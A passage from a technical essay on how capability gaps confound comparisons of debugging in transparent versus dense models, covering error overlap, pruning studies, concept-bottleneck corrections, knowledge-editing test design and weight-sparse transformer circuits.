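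The coefficients that Kim and colleagues published for the second leaderboard predict how often two models from different companies agree on shared errors. The predicted agreement is about 74% if both models are one standard deviation above average accuracy, 58% if one is one standard deviation above and the other one below, and 52% if both are one below. The trend is only a correlation, and the strongest models may resemble each other partly because their developers use much of the same training text.

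Debugging comparisons may therefore depend on the capability level at which researchers match a transparent and a dense model, as well as on whether they match them at all. If the trend extends to transparent models, two strong models will have more similar failures than two weak ones. Transparent models are often weak, so researchers who match them with a smaller dense model are comparing models at the level where failures tend to differ most.

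### Ninety image classifiers of different sizes

The most detailed measurements of how errors change with model size come from Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026), in *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*. They trained 90 image classifiers, with between 22 thousand and 19.8 million weights, on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes with 10,000 test images. The classifiers came from 18 designs, each trained from five random seeds. Eight designs were plain convolutional networks called ScaleCNN, and ten were versions of MobileNetV2, a network designed to run efficiently on small devices. Within each family, only the width of the layers varied. They trained each network from scratch instead of cutting down a larger one. Researchers also usually train the transparent and dense models they compare from scratch.

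The smallest ScaleCNN classified 41.7% of the test images correctly and the largest, with 4.7 million weights, 75.3%. The Jaccard index between their errors was 0.35. Alnemari and colleagues calculated that the index would be 0.21 if the errors were unrelated, and 0.42, the highest value possible at these accuracies, if the small network made every error the large one made. When they compared smallest networks that differed only in their random seed, the index was 0.70. They conclude that shrinking a network changes which images it gets wrong as well as how many, and write that the 200-fold reduction "changes the identity of 65% of errors".

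That sentence overstates the change. An index of 0.35 at these accuracies means that, out of 10,000 images, the large network gets about 2,470 wrong, the small one gets about 5,830 wrong, and about 2,150 of these errors are shared. So the small network also gets wrong 87% of the images that the large one does. About 3,680 errors are the small network's alone, which is more than nine-tenths of the errors that the two don't share.

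That leaves about 320 images that the small network gets right and the large one gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls cases where a better model fails and a worse one succeeds negative flips. Here they make up about 8% of the images that the small network gets right. Some inputs may systematically cause negative flips. *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) found images on which accuracy does not rise steadily as models improve, particularly for models trained from scratch. But chance also produces many flips. Two copies of the smallest ScaleCNN with different seeds each get about 1,000 images right that the other gets wrong, three times as many as the 320.

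Kappa puts these comparisons on a common scale. Alnemari and colleagues did not calculate it, but their average accuracies and Jaccard indices are enough to estimate it. The table below gives estimates for three pairs of networks.

| Pair | Accuracies | Jaccard index | Index if unrelated | Approximate kappa | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest and largest ScaleCNN | 41.7%, 75.3% | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
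| Smallest ScaleCNN, two seeds | 41.7%, 41.7% | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Largest ScaleCNN and a MobileNetV2 with 9 million weights | 75.3%, 70.0% | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The kappa between the smallest and largest networks is 0.26, compared with 0.58 between seeds. Most of this drop reflects the accuracy gap, because 0.26 is more than two-thirds of the maximum possible for two networks with those accuracies. The small network's bug list still contains thousands of failures that the large network's list lacks.

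The additional failures fall more heavily on the harder classes. The smallest ScaleCNN averaged 10% accuracy on its five hardest classes, and the largest averaged 53%. The hard classes include pairs that look alike, such as boys and girls or maples and oaks. Accuracy on the five easiest classes rose only from 78% to 94%. Alnemari and colleagues describe the small networks as concentrating on the easy classes and nearly abandoning the hard ones.

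The small network, however, makes a larger share of its errors on easy classes than the large one does. It makes about 110 errors on the 500 test images in its five easiest classes (1.9% of its errors), compared with about 30 for the large network (1.2%). On the five hardest classes, the small network makes about 450 errors (7.7%) and the large one about 240 (9.6%). This gives some support to the assumption in the earlier worked example that a weaker model's list contains proportionally more of the easy cases, but only weakly, because people don't necessarily find it easy to explain errors in classes that networks recognise easily.

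Small and large models also differ in how well their confidence indicates their errors. The smallest ScaleCNN averaged 57% confidence when right and 32% when wrong, and its overall average of 42.5% was close to its accuracy. A ScaleCNN with 1.2 million weights averaged 83% confidence at 72% accuracy. An analyst who looks for bugs among a model's confident answers would find more in the larger network, even though it is much more accurate.

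Alnemari and colleagues also compared the two families and found that different architectures with similar numbers of weights made more similar errors than the same architecture at different sizes. The third row of the table fits this, although the MobileNetV2 in that row has about twice as many weights as the ScaleCNN. The researchers attribute the pattern to size, but accuracy explains it at least as well. When they increased MobileNetV2 from 9 million to 19.8 million weights, its accuracy hardly changed, and its overlap with the largest ScaleCNN fell only from 0.573 to 0.567.

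If capability shapes errors more than architecture does, transparent and dense models of equal capability might have similar failures. But the evidence from the classifiers is limited to one dataset of very small pictures and two families of convolutional networks, which were not compared at matched capability. With about 2.5 million weights, ScaleCNN reached 73.8% accuracy and MobileNetV2 reached 67.0%.

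### Pruned networks with nearly the same accuracy

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero so that it needs less compute to run. It can show which inputs a network gets wrong when its accuracy hardly changes. It also resembles the training of weight-sparse transformers, though pruned networks usually keep far more of their weights and are not designed to be readable.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019, later revised), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at each of several levels of pruning. Removing half the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.68% to 75.87%, but accuracy relative to the overall average changed by a statistically significant amount in 170 of the 1,000 classes. The classes whose relative accuracy fell lost more, on average, than the classes whose relative accuracy rose gained. The label that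 most of the 30 networks gave an image also changed for 2,193 images, about 4% of the test set.

The count of 170 affected classes is more reliable than the count of 2,193 images. With 1,000 classes and a significance threshold of 5%, about 50 classes would pass the test by chance, so the effect is real, but some of the 170 are probably false alarms. When Hooker and colleagues only stored the weights as 16-bit numbers, accuracy stayed at 76.65%, but 2,019 images still got a different usual label, so much of the 2,193 may be ordinary variation between sets of networks. The effect is clearer with heavier pruning. Removing 90% of the weights changed the usual label of 5,136 images and affected 637 classes, but it also lowered accuracy to 72.60%.

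The images that changed label were hard even for unpruned networks, which got only about 40% of a sample of them right, compared with 77% of all images. Hooker and colleagues also asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images. Of the images that changed label, 44% required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. Wrong or inadequate labels were also more common among them, at 20% compared with 9%. Some of the differences between two models' lists of errors will therefore be disputable cases, which an analyst might spend an hour on without finding a bug.

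Pruning can change which inputs a network gets wrong even when accuracy improves. In a second study, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair. With half the weights removed, accuracy rose slightly, from 94.73% to 94.81%, but the label the networks usually gave changed for 638 images. With 95% removed, accuracy was still 93.39%, but the rate at which the networks wrongly called men blond had risen by 50% relative to its starting value, compared with 6% for women. Blond men made up less than 1% of the training photographs.

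Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, explain why small groups suffer most. For a group a, they show that the increase in loss from pruning is at most about

‖gₐ‖ · ‖Δ‖ + ½ λₐ ‖Δ‖²

where Δ is the change in the weights, gₐ is the gradient of the group's loss, and λₐ is the greatest curvature of that loss. The gradient measures how steeply the group's loss changes as the weights move. Training pushes the average gradient over all examples towards zero, and since large groups dominate the average, small groups tend to keep steeper gradients. The same change in weights can then cost them more. The curvature term tends to be large for groups whose examples lie close to the line between two answers. Both terms are upper limits, so they show which groups are exposed to a loss without proving that the loss will happen. But in Tran and colleagues'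 tests on photographs of faces, the group with 42% of the examples kept its accuracy under heavy pruning, and the group with 7% lost much of its own.

Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues later found similar effects in text in *As easy as PIE* (2025). They pruned two kinds of language model in eight ways, training 30 copies of each version. When BERT, a widely used transformer, lost half its weights, its accuracy dropped modestly under most methods, but 9% to 13% of film reviews changed their usual classification as positive or negative. For the BiLSTM, an older type of network, the share was 3% to 5%. The affected texts were longer and harder to read than average. The researchers also stress that accuracy fell much further on these texts than overall, but this is partly because they selected texts whose predictions had changed.

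Pruning can also change how current language models fail. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B without retraining it, then tested it on questions in nine languages, both with free answers and with multiple choice. In English, the accuracy of its free answers fell by only 1.1 points. But for 12% of the English questions that the original model had got right in both formats, the pruned model still chose the right answer from the list but no longer produced it freely. In Swahili, free-answer accuracy fell by 21.3 points, and the pruned model failed in this way on 39% of the questions that the original had got right in both formats.

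*To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) examined how pruning affected a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, on mathematics problems it had solved before pruning. Among the harder problems in a standard test, it still solved 89% with a tenth of its weights removed and 68% with half removed. With half removed, it never finished reasoning on 19% of the problems and finished with a wrong answer on 13%. Some of these losses may be due to chance, since a model that samples its answers will not solve the same problems every time. But failing to stop is a different problem from calculating incorrectly, and it might be rare among the original model's errors.

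### From wrong answers to bug lists

A transparent and a dense model with equal accuracy would still fail on different inputs. Suppose both classify 85% of 1,000 photographs correctly and their kappa is 0.6, about what the seeds and the two architectures reached in the table above. Each model makes 150 errors, but they share only about 99. About a third of each model's errors are therefore ones the other doesn't make, and one of these could be the conspicuous failure that leads an analyst to a bug.

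However, two training runs of the same dense model might differ almost as much. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that such disagreement on medical images shrank when a larger network was also clearly more accurate, with up to 12.8% more images getting stable predictions. When the larger network was no more accurate, stability hardly changed. Researchers therefore need to know how much the dense model's failures vary between seeds before they can attribute a difference in failures to transparency. That variation may be greater for the weaker of the two models.

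The less accurate model also has a longer list of failures, and the additional ones may be unusually easy to fix. Wen and colleagues found that when the pruned Qwen model could recognise the right answer but not produce it, the answer's first token (a word or part of a word) typically ranked third or fourth among the model's candidates. The typical rank was 17 for questions that the original model had already got wrong. When the pruned model answered ten times, it produced the right answer at least once for about 31% of its failures, compared with 20% for the original model's failures. Adding one worked example to the prompt cut the gap between the two models in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5.

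An experiment that gave one team the original model and another the pruned one could easily find that the second team repaired a larger share of its failures, even if neither team examined its model's internals. Transparent models might behave differently, because they are trained under their constraint from the start and may never acquire the missing knowledge. Results from the smaller Qwen models suggest this, since pruning more often left them unable to recognise the right answer.

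Two models can fail on the same inputs because of different bugs. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment with planted backgrounds, one bug caused the model to get a third of the water birds photographed on land wrong. A model without that bug could still get many of the same photographs wrong if, for example, they were blurred. Geirhos and colleagues likewise treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for two models to use the same strategy. If two models' failures overlap less than those of models that differ only in seed, that is good evidence that they have different bugs, but high overlap is only weak evidence that they have the same ones.

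## Studies that compare bug-finding and editing without matching the models

Researchers often compare transparent and dense models without matching them first, so the models differ in accuracy and in how they fail. Such a study can still be informative, but readers have to work out which model the accuracy gap favours. That depends on what people did with the models and how the researchers scored it.

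### Correcting the concepts in a bottleneck

Koh and colleagues tested how much a concept bottleneck improves when its concept values are corrected. A program, which they call an oracle, made the corrections instead of a person, replacing predicted values with the true ones. For the knee x-rays, the oracle started with the concept whose correction had helped most on a separate set of x-rays. Before any corrections, the bottlenecks' root mean square error was between 0.418 and 0.435 on an arthritis scale from 0 to 3, and the standard network's was 0.441. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the bottlenecks' error to about 0.3.

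The accuracy gap can't explain this improvement, because the bottlenecks started slightly ahead. But only the bottlenecks were given the oracle's values, which came mostly from a radiologist who had looked at the same x-ray. A radiologist could also improve the standard network's results, for example by overruling grades that looked wrong. Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist working with a bottleneck might do better than either alone, but say that showing this would take careful studies with people.

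The gap matters more on the bird photographs, where the standard network beat every bottleneck. The researchers also trained an independent bottleneck, whose final part learned from true concept values instead of predicted ones, and its error of 24.0% was close to the sequential one's. Corrections helped the independent bottleneck most, while the joint bottleneck, whose error was closest to the standard network's, did not improve. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if models with more error have more room to improve. But that isn't the whole explanation, because the independent and sequential bottlenecks started with almost the same error and the independent one still gained more.

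Koh and colleagues suspected that part of the difference came from how they inserted the corrections. The final part of the joint and sequential models takes unbounded scores, so they had to choose a score to stand for "true". They then trained a joint bottleneck that passes on probabilities instead. Corrections worked better in this version, but its error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra gain came from having more errors to fix.

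One comparison in the x-ray experiments largely avoids this problem. When Koh and colleagues used a linear layer instead of a small network to turn concepts into a grade, the accuracy of the grades and concepts stayed about the same, but corrections helped less. The researchers could not explain why. Two models can perform about equally well and still respond differently to the same corrections.

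The bird results are also optimistic. The annotators' labels were noisy, so the researchers gave every bird of a species the attributes that most annotators had chosen for that species. The oracle's "true" values for a photograph therefore came from the bird's species, which the model was trying to identify. A person correcting attributes by eye would make mistakes and would see birds that don't look typical of their species. Saralajew and colleagues' classifiers used annotators' labels for individual photographs and identified only 37.5% of the birds correctly, so real corrections might help much less.

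Ghosh and colleagues ran a similar test on models whose initial accuracy varied more. Their method turns a black box into several small rule-based models, each of which handles some of the photographs. With a ResNet-101 backbone, these models correctly identified 86% of the birds in the 90% of photographs they handled, well above the accuracy of the sequential bottleneck and the concept embedding model. The rule-based models were more accurate than the other models after the oracle's corrections, but they had also been more accurate before them.

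The researchers also found that corrections generally helped the ResNet versions more than the vision transformer versions. The ResNet versions had more errors to correct, more than twice as many for the sequential bottleneck. The stronger models therefore do better on final accuracy, while the weaker ones do better on gains from correction. The original black boxes have no concept values to correct, so the test has no dense baseline.

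### People judging explanations

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on 950 people recruited online, most of whom knew little about machine learning. They compared three transparent image classifiers with a dense ResNet-50. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of a photograph and shows it as a heatmap. ProtoPNet compares regions with prototypes, which are patches of training photographs that it has learned to treat as typical of a class. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. For the dense network, they used Grad-CAM, a method applied after training that produces a heatmap of the regions that mattered for a prediction.

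In one task, each participant saw ten photographs, each with a prediction and its explanation, and judged whether each prediction was right. Five of the ten predictions were right. The accuracies below come from the supplementary material for *HIVE*.

| Photographs | Model | Model's accuracy | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
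| Birds | ResNet-50 (dense) | 81.0% | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| Birds | BagNet | 74.2% | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| Birds | ProtoPNet | 79.9% | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| Birds | ProtoTree | 81.7% | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 (dense) | 76.1% | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 |
| ImageNet | BagNet | 66.7% | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 |

The last column shows how well people told right predictions from wrong ones. A weaker model might have an advantage here, because it also fails on easy photographs, where a wrong answer may be obvious. The bird results for BagNet fit this idea, but the ImageNet results don't. There, BagNet trailed the ResNet by even more in accuracy, yet people were much worse at telling its right and wrong predictions apart. Fifty people did each version of the task, so the percentages in the two "believed" columns have standard errors of 3 to 5 points, and some of the differences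 may be noise.

In a second task, participants did best with the dense model. They saw four explanations for the same photograph, without class names, and had to choose the one for the correct class. When the model's prediction was right, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time with the ResNet's heatmaps, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. Guessing would give 25%. Differences in model accuracy explain little of this, since ProtoTree was the most accurate of the four bird classifiers and people did worst with it.

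The explanations differed in format as well as in the models behind them. ProtoPNet's consisted of photographs from the training set, which the ordinary heatmaps lacked. When Kim and colleagues added example photographs to the heatmaps, people spotted slightly more of the wrong bird predictions, 36.8% instead of 32.8% for the ResNet. The researchers had also simplified the prototype models, whose full explanations overwhelmed people in pilot tests. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes the study for sorting the prototypes by class and hiding how strongly each one matched the photograph, because most of these models do not reach decisions that way. If so, the study may have underestimated the transparent models for reasons unrelated to their accuracy.

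Showing equal numbers of right and wrong predictions also removed an advantage that the weaker model would have had in practice. Someone checking random bird photographs would need to look at about 105 of the ResNet's predictions to see 20 errors, but only about 78 of BagNet's. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) criticises studies that skip this search by showing people only cases that contain a bug. In its example, a film-review classifier had learned a false rule about the word "movie", and a randomly chosen review had less than a 3.3% chance of revealing it. Kim and colleagues' participants judged single predictions and didn't look for bugs of this kind.

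Kim and colleagues also asked how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for people to prefer it to one with explanations. On average, participants wanted 6.2 extra points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones. These margins depend on the accuracy of the model participants had just seen, so they are not a clean measure of how much people value explanations. For high-risk uses, people who had done the first task wanted 17.5 extra points over BagNet on ImageNet and 5.1 over ProtoTree on birds. Adding these margins to the models' accuracies gives 84% and 87%, and the totals for all six rows of the table lie between 84% and 89%. Many participants may have had a minimum accuracy in mind, though the totals vary more among people who did the second task, from 78% to 91%.

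### Removing unwanted behaviour from language models

Guide Labs, a company that builds transparent language models, has published demonstrations of such a repair on Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion weights and a module of readable concepts. Its *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes identifying the concepts behind a harmful output, tracing the output to training documents, and then suppressing those concepts while the model is running. In one case, a prompt had led the model to write instructions for explosive devices. The company's *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* also gives a few examples of removing unwanted concepts.

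Examples like these show that the repair can work, but they don't give a success rate or show that it is easier than repairing a dense model. People can also edit dense models. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 papers on finding the parts of ordinary language models that cause a behaviour and changing that behaviour, for instance by scaling internal values up or down. A fair comparison would use the best of these methods on the dense model.

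Such a study would also have to account for a capability gap. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The gap therefore reflects both the architecture and the smaller amount of training compute. How the gap would affect a test of harmful outputs is hard to predict. A model that knows less chemistry has fewer dangerous details to suppress, which could make a repair look more complete. It might also give garbled instructions that a grader would count as harmless even without the repair.

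*BiasEdit* (2025) edits ordinary language models to make them less prone to stereotypes. The more biased a model was, the more the editing changed it. If a transparent and a dense model start with different amounts of bias, the more biased one will probably improve more, even if the editing method works equally well on both.

A successful repair of a transparent model may not depend on anyone reading it. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes a classifier for toxic text that makes its predictions through concepts. To reduce its bias against comments that mention particular groups, the researchers trained a gate on the concept values. The training balanced keeping the original predictions, reducing false alarms about identity groups, and making the model less sensitive to swapping one group's name for another's. Nobody named the concepts or picked out those related to identity. The researchers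 warn against reading the result as "uniformly better". A similar gate could probably be trained on a dense model's features, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether readable concepts help people fix bias.

### Different models need different edits

A weaker model may make cruder errors, so one edit can correct many of them. Suppose a weak language model gives a country's largest city whenever someone asks for its capital. It will answer Sydney for Australia, Istanbul for Turkey and São Paulo for Brazil, and one edit could fix all three. A stronger model might get only Australia wrong. The same amount of work would then fix three answers in the weak model and one in the strong model, regardless of how transparent either model is.

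Architecture also affects which bugs a model can have. Idahl and colleagues note that a model that ignores word order can't learn a false rule about where a word appears in a sentence. Koh and colleagues found a less extreme case with birds. They gave each species its own kind of background in the training photographs, then changed the backgrounds for the test. The standard dense network, which had been the most accurate on ordinary photographs, got 62.7% wrong, compared with 48.2% to 49.6% for the bottleneck models. The dense network had learned more of the planted bug, so an analyst would have had a larger and more conspicuous problem to find in it.

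In knowledge editing, researchers change a single fact in a language model, such as the city where a company has its headquarters. They usually check that the model gives the new answer, even to a reworded question, and that its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. To find where the model stores a fact, they may scramble the question until the model gets it wrong, then restore internal values one at a time to see which bring back the right answer. This works only if the model answered the original question correctly. A researcher can still insert a fact that the model never learned, but that is a different task from replacing an old answer.

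Side effects are also hard to compare, because which model looks more damaged can depend on the measure. Suppose that after an edit, a dense model's score on a general test falls from 90% to 87%, and a transparent model's falls from 60% to 58%. The dense model has lost more points, but each model has lost a thirtieth of its score. If the test is multiple choice with four options, guessing alone would give 25%, so the dense model has lost 3 of its 65 points above guessing (4.6%), and the transparent model has lost 2 of 35 (5.7%).

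### Testing only on known facts

Studies usually handle missing knowledge by testing edits only on facts that the model already recalls correctly. This works well for comparing two editing methods on one model, because both methods are tested on the same facts. But if two models know different facts, the filter leaves each model with a different set of test facts.

Suppose researchers have 1,000 facts, 400 of them common and 600 rare.

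| | Common facts | Rare facts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model knows | 380 | 320 | 700 |
| Transparent model knows | 340 | 60 | 400 |
| Both know | 330 | 50 | 380 |

Suppose also that editing works equally well in both models, succeeding on 90% of common facts and 60% of rare ones. If the researchers test each model on the facts it knows, the dense model's success rate is (342 + 192) / 700, or 76.3%, and the transparent model's is (306 + 36) / 400, or 85.5%. The transparent model looks about 9 points more editable only because it knows few of the rare facts.

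Testing both models on the 380 facts in the intersection removes this false advantage, and both score 86%. But the intersection leaves out 320 of the facts that the dense model knows, including 270 of its 320 rare ones, and 87% of what remains is common facts. The test could therefore miss most of a benefit limited to rare facts. Suppose the models did equally well on common facts, but edits to rare facts succeeded 80% of the time in the transparent model and 60% in the dense one. The transparent model would lead by less than 3 points on the intersection, but by 9 if the researchers weighted both models' success rates by the dense model's mix of common and rare facts.

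The filter also depends on how researchers decide whether a model knows a fact. With four-option questions, the transparent model would correctly guess about 135 of the 540 rare facts it doesn't know, more than twice the 60 it does know. Asking each question in several ways would remove most of these lucky guesses.

Even if a test perfectly identified the facts each model has learned, one model may have learned the shared facts better than the other. The 50 rare facts that both have learned are nearly all of the transparent model's rare facts, and it may have barely learned some of them, but they may be among the dense model's best-learned rare facts. If weakly learned facts are easier to overwrite, edits will succeed more often in the transparent model even though both models are tested on the same questions.

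## Comparisons of separately trained models matched on loss, size or compute

Much of the trouble with unmatched studies comes from a capability gap that exists before debugging starts, so researchers may try to match the models first. They can make the dense model smaller or train it less until it does no better than the transparent one, or they can enlarge the transparent model until it catches up. They can also train both with the same amount of compute and accept any remaining gap.

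A weakened dense model may have different bugs from the one that people deploy. *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested how readily the Pythia models, dense language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, reproduce social stereotypes. The models with fewer than a billion weights did very well before any editing, apparently because they hadn't learned the stereotypes. An analyst given one of these as the matched dense model would have found little to repair.

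Enlarging the transparent model avoids that problem, but the larger model takes more compute to train and run, so some of its apparent advantage may come from the extra resources. Matching on compute shows what each kind of model can do with the same resources, but it leaves the capability gap in place. Matching on loss can also reintroduce post-treatment bias, though the risk is smaller when both models are trained on the same data with the same recipe.

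### Weight-sparse and dense transformers with the same loss

Gao and colleagues matched models on loss. They trained their weight-sparse transformers on Python code that larger language models had generated, gradually tightening the limit on nonzero weights over the first half of training. They wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. One is the quotation-mark task described earlier. In another, the model must follow a variable's name with `.add` if the variable started out as a set, or `+=` if it started out as a string.

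For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the network that could do it alone, which they call a circuit. They attached a switch to every node, meaning a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the model's running state. They then trained the switches to turn off as many nodes as possible while keeping the task loss low. Turning a node off fixed it at its average value over the training text. The target loss was usually 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right answer. They measured a circuit's size by its edges, the nonzero weights that join the remaining nodes.

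The weight-sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with similar loss on the training text, and the ratio was roughly the same at every target loss. Gao and colleagues retuned the pruning settings for each combination of model and task, which made the search fair to the dense model as well.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. The compute used to train the weight-sparse model could have trained a much better dense model, which was not part of the comparison.

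Counting edges also favours the weight-sparse model to some extent. If ten channels feed ten neurons, a dense network has a hundred edges between them whatever the neurons do, while a network with one nonzero weight in a thousand may have only a handful. Fewer edges mean less to read, but a 16-fold difference in edges need not mean that people understand the circuit 16 times faster. Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, so they worked through three weight-sparse circuits by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple and spent about a researcher-day on each.

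### The bracket bug

One of those three circuits contains the list bug mentioned earlier. The task is to close a Python list with one bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, and a second triggers two closing brackets only when that average is high enough.

Suppose the signal is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, and the threshold is 0.075. A flat list of 20 tokens averages 1/20, or 0.05, so the model writes one closing bracket. A nested list of the same length averages 2/20, or 0.10, so the model writes two. This works for short lists, but the average depends on the length of the text. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model closes it as if it were flat. If a code comment with two stray opening brackets adds four tokens before the flat list, the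 average rises to 3/24, or 0.125, and the model closes the flat list as if it were nested.

Gao and colleagues predicted both failures from the circuit and then produced them. They ran the long-list test on the whole network, not just the pruned circuit, and the errors varied with the strength of the depth signal. Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists.

This is the best example so far of someone finding a bug by reading a transparent model. The dense model had the same bug, so it isn't specific to weight sparsity. If the bug is common among models at this level, people could use a transparent model to predict where a dense one will fail. The transfer also suggests that matching on loss can produce two models with the same bug, which a fair comparison of debugging requires.

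Nobody compared how long it takes to find the bug in each kind of model. Gao and colleagues already knew what to try when they turned to the dense models, so their result doesn't show how long an analyst would have needed to find the bug there. Someone who tested longer and longer lists might have found it in an hour without looking inside either model. The dense models may also lose track of brackets for some other reason, in which case a repair designed for the weight-sparse circuit would not work on them.

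Gao and colleagues had also chosen the task before they looked for the circuit, whereas a person debugging a model often doesn't know which behaviour is faulty. They counted 41 edges between the four main components of the quote-closing circuit and the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them, so a reader who didn't know the task might still work out the circuit from the weights alone. The six channels of the bracket circuit have 283 such edges, and the researchers thought this circuit would be hard to trace without data from the task.

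Gao and colleagues also compared the losses of weight-sparse and dense models on individual tokens. The losses were strongly correlated, about as strongly as those of two dense models trained from different seeds. The researchers present this as preliminary evidence that the two kinds of model behave somewhat similarly, and it is the main reason to think that debugging them would start from similar lists of failures. However, much of the correlation probably comes from the text itself, since a colon after `else` is easy for any model to predict and an arbitrary variable name is hard. Two models could have similar losses on nearly all such tokens and still differ on the few where one of them has a bug.

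### When the small circuit is not what the model uses

A replication with small models trained on simple English stories partly confirmed the circuit-size result. The weight-sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model for choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and for a harder version of that task with two names. On the third task, ending a sentence with a question mark or a full stop, only two of the weight-sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

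The same experiments cast doubt on whether a pruned circuit shows how the whole model works, because pruning can assemble a mechanism the network never used if it has enough parts to choose from. One test treated "is" as the correct word after a boy's name and "when" as the correct word after a girl's name. This rule makes no sense, so no model had learned it, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The ordinary pronoun task took about 10 nodes.

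The two-name task shows how this could mislead someone looking for bugs. In a sentence that begins "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him". The sentences used for pruning always paired a boy with a girl, so a circuit could also succeed by looking only at the second name and choosing the opposite gender. Of 100 pruning runs from different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those found only a circuit that fails when both names have the same gender. The full model got 81% of same-gender sentences right. An analyst who trusted such a circuit would have reported a serious bug that the model doesn't have.

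Gao and colleagues guarded against this in the bracket case by testing the long-list prediction on the full model. They also found that removing a circuit's nodes from the intact network badly damages its performance on the task, which shows that the nodes matter but not that the circuit is complete. The replication froze removed nodes at zero instead of at their average because that gave smaller circuits, but this may have made the circuits less faithful. Its findings are a criticism of the pruning method and leave open whether weight-sparse training makes networks easier to understand. They still weaken the 16-fold figure, because nobody knows whether pruning misrepresents dense models more or less than weight-sparse ones.

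### Explaining one weight at a time

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* examines single weights instead of pruning. The researchers remove a weight, see which tokens the change affects most, and ask a language model to write a short Python function that picks out those places. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' Python model, the function checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

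They then test the function by removing the weight everywhere except where the function holds:

recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀) / (CE_∅ − CE₀)

CE₀ is the loss of the intact model, CE_∅ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and CE_f the loss with the weight kept only where the function f holds. If removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010, and keeping it only where f holds leaves the loss 0.0001 above normal, recovery is 0.9. The inverse is the same quantity calculated with the weight kept only where f does not hold. A weight's score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, and the weight counts as interpretable if the score is at least 0.75. The function must hold at no more than half of all positions, because one that held everywhere would give full recovery without explaining the weight.

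The strictest version of the test scored each function on ten samples of text that the language model had not seen.

| Model | Training text | Weights set to zero | Loss given | Nonzero weights that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' model | Python | about 99% | 2.34 | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse story model | Simple stories | about 98% | 2.98 | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | Simple stories | none | not given | 1.5% |
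| Pythia-70m (dense) | Broad mix of text | none | not given | 0.4% |

The two story models come from the replication and are the only pair with the same architecture and training data. Comparing the Python model with Pythia-70m mixes the effect of sparsity with the difference between code and general text. The researchers describe the dense models as comparable in size, which for the story pair means the same number of weights, including zeros. They don't report the dense models' losses, so it is unclear whether either pair is matched on capability. A network with 98% of its weights set to zero usually has a higher loss than a dense network of the same size.

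Capability could affect the result. Most of the functions test a single token or its immediate neighbours, and the method can't express ideas such as "this word refers to a person". A weaker model may rely more on local patterns, which the method can describe, so a smaller dense model with the same loss as the weight-sparse one might have scored above 1.5%. I would still expect a gap, because the models ranked in the same order within every band of weight importance, at every threshold, and with each of the four language models used to write the functions, though the percentages shifted by up to about 30 points depending on the language model.

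The percentages are also shares of very different totals. For every 1,000 weights in the dense story model, about 15 pass the test. The weight-sparse model has only about 20 nonzero weights per 1,000, and about 2 of those pass. The dense model therefore has more weights that people could interpret, but also about 985 per 1,000 that they couldn't. For someone who wants to account for a model's whole behaviour, the share matters more than the count. The study did not test whether a higher share or a higher count helps people find or fix bugs, and the functions describe when a weight matters but not what it does.

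### Enlarging the transparent model

An older design matched on loss by letting the transparent model grow. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, gave every word in the vocabulary 16 sense vectors, which stay the same in every sentence. To predict the next word, the model adds up the sense vectors of all the words so far:

o = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗⱼ C(xⱼ)ₗ

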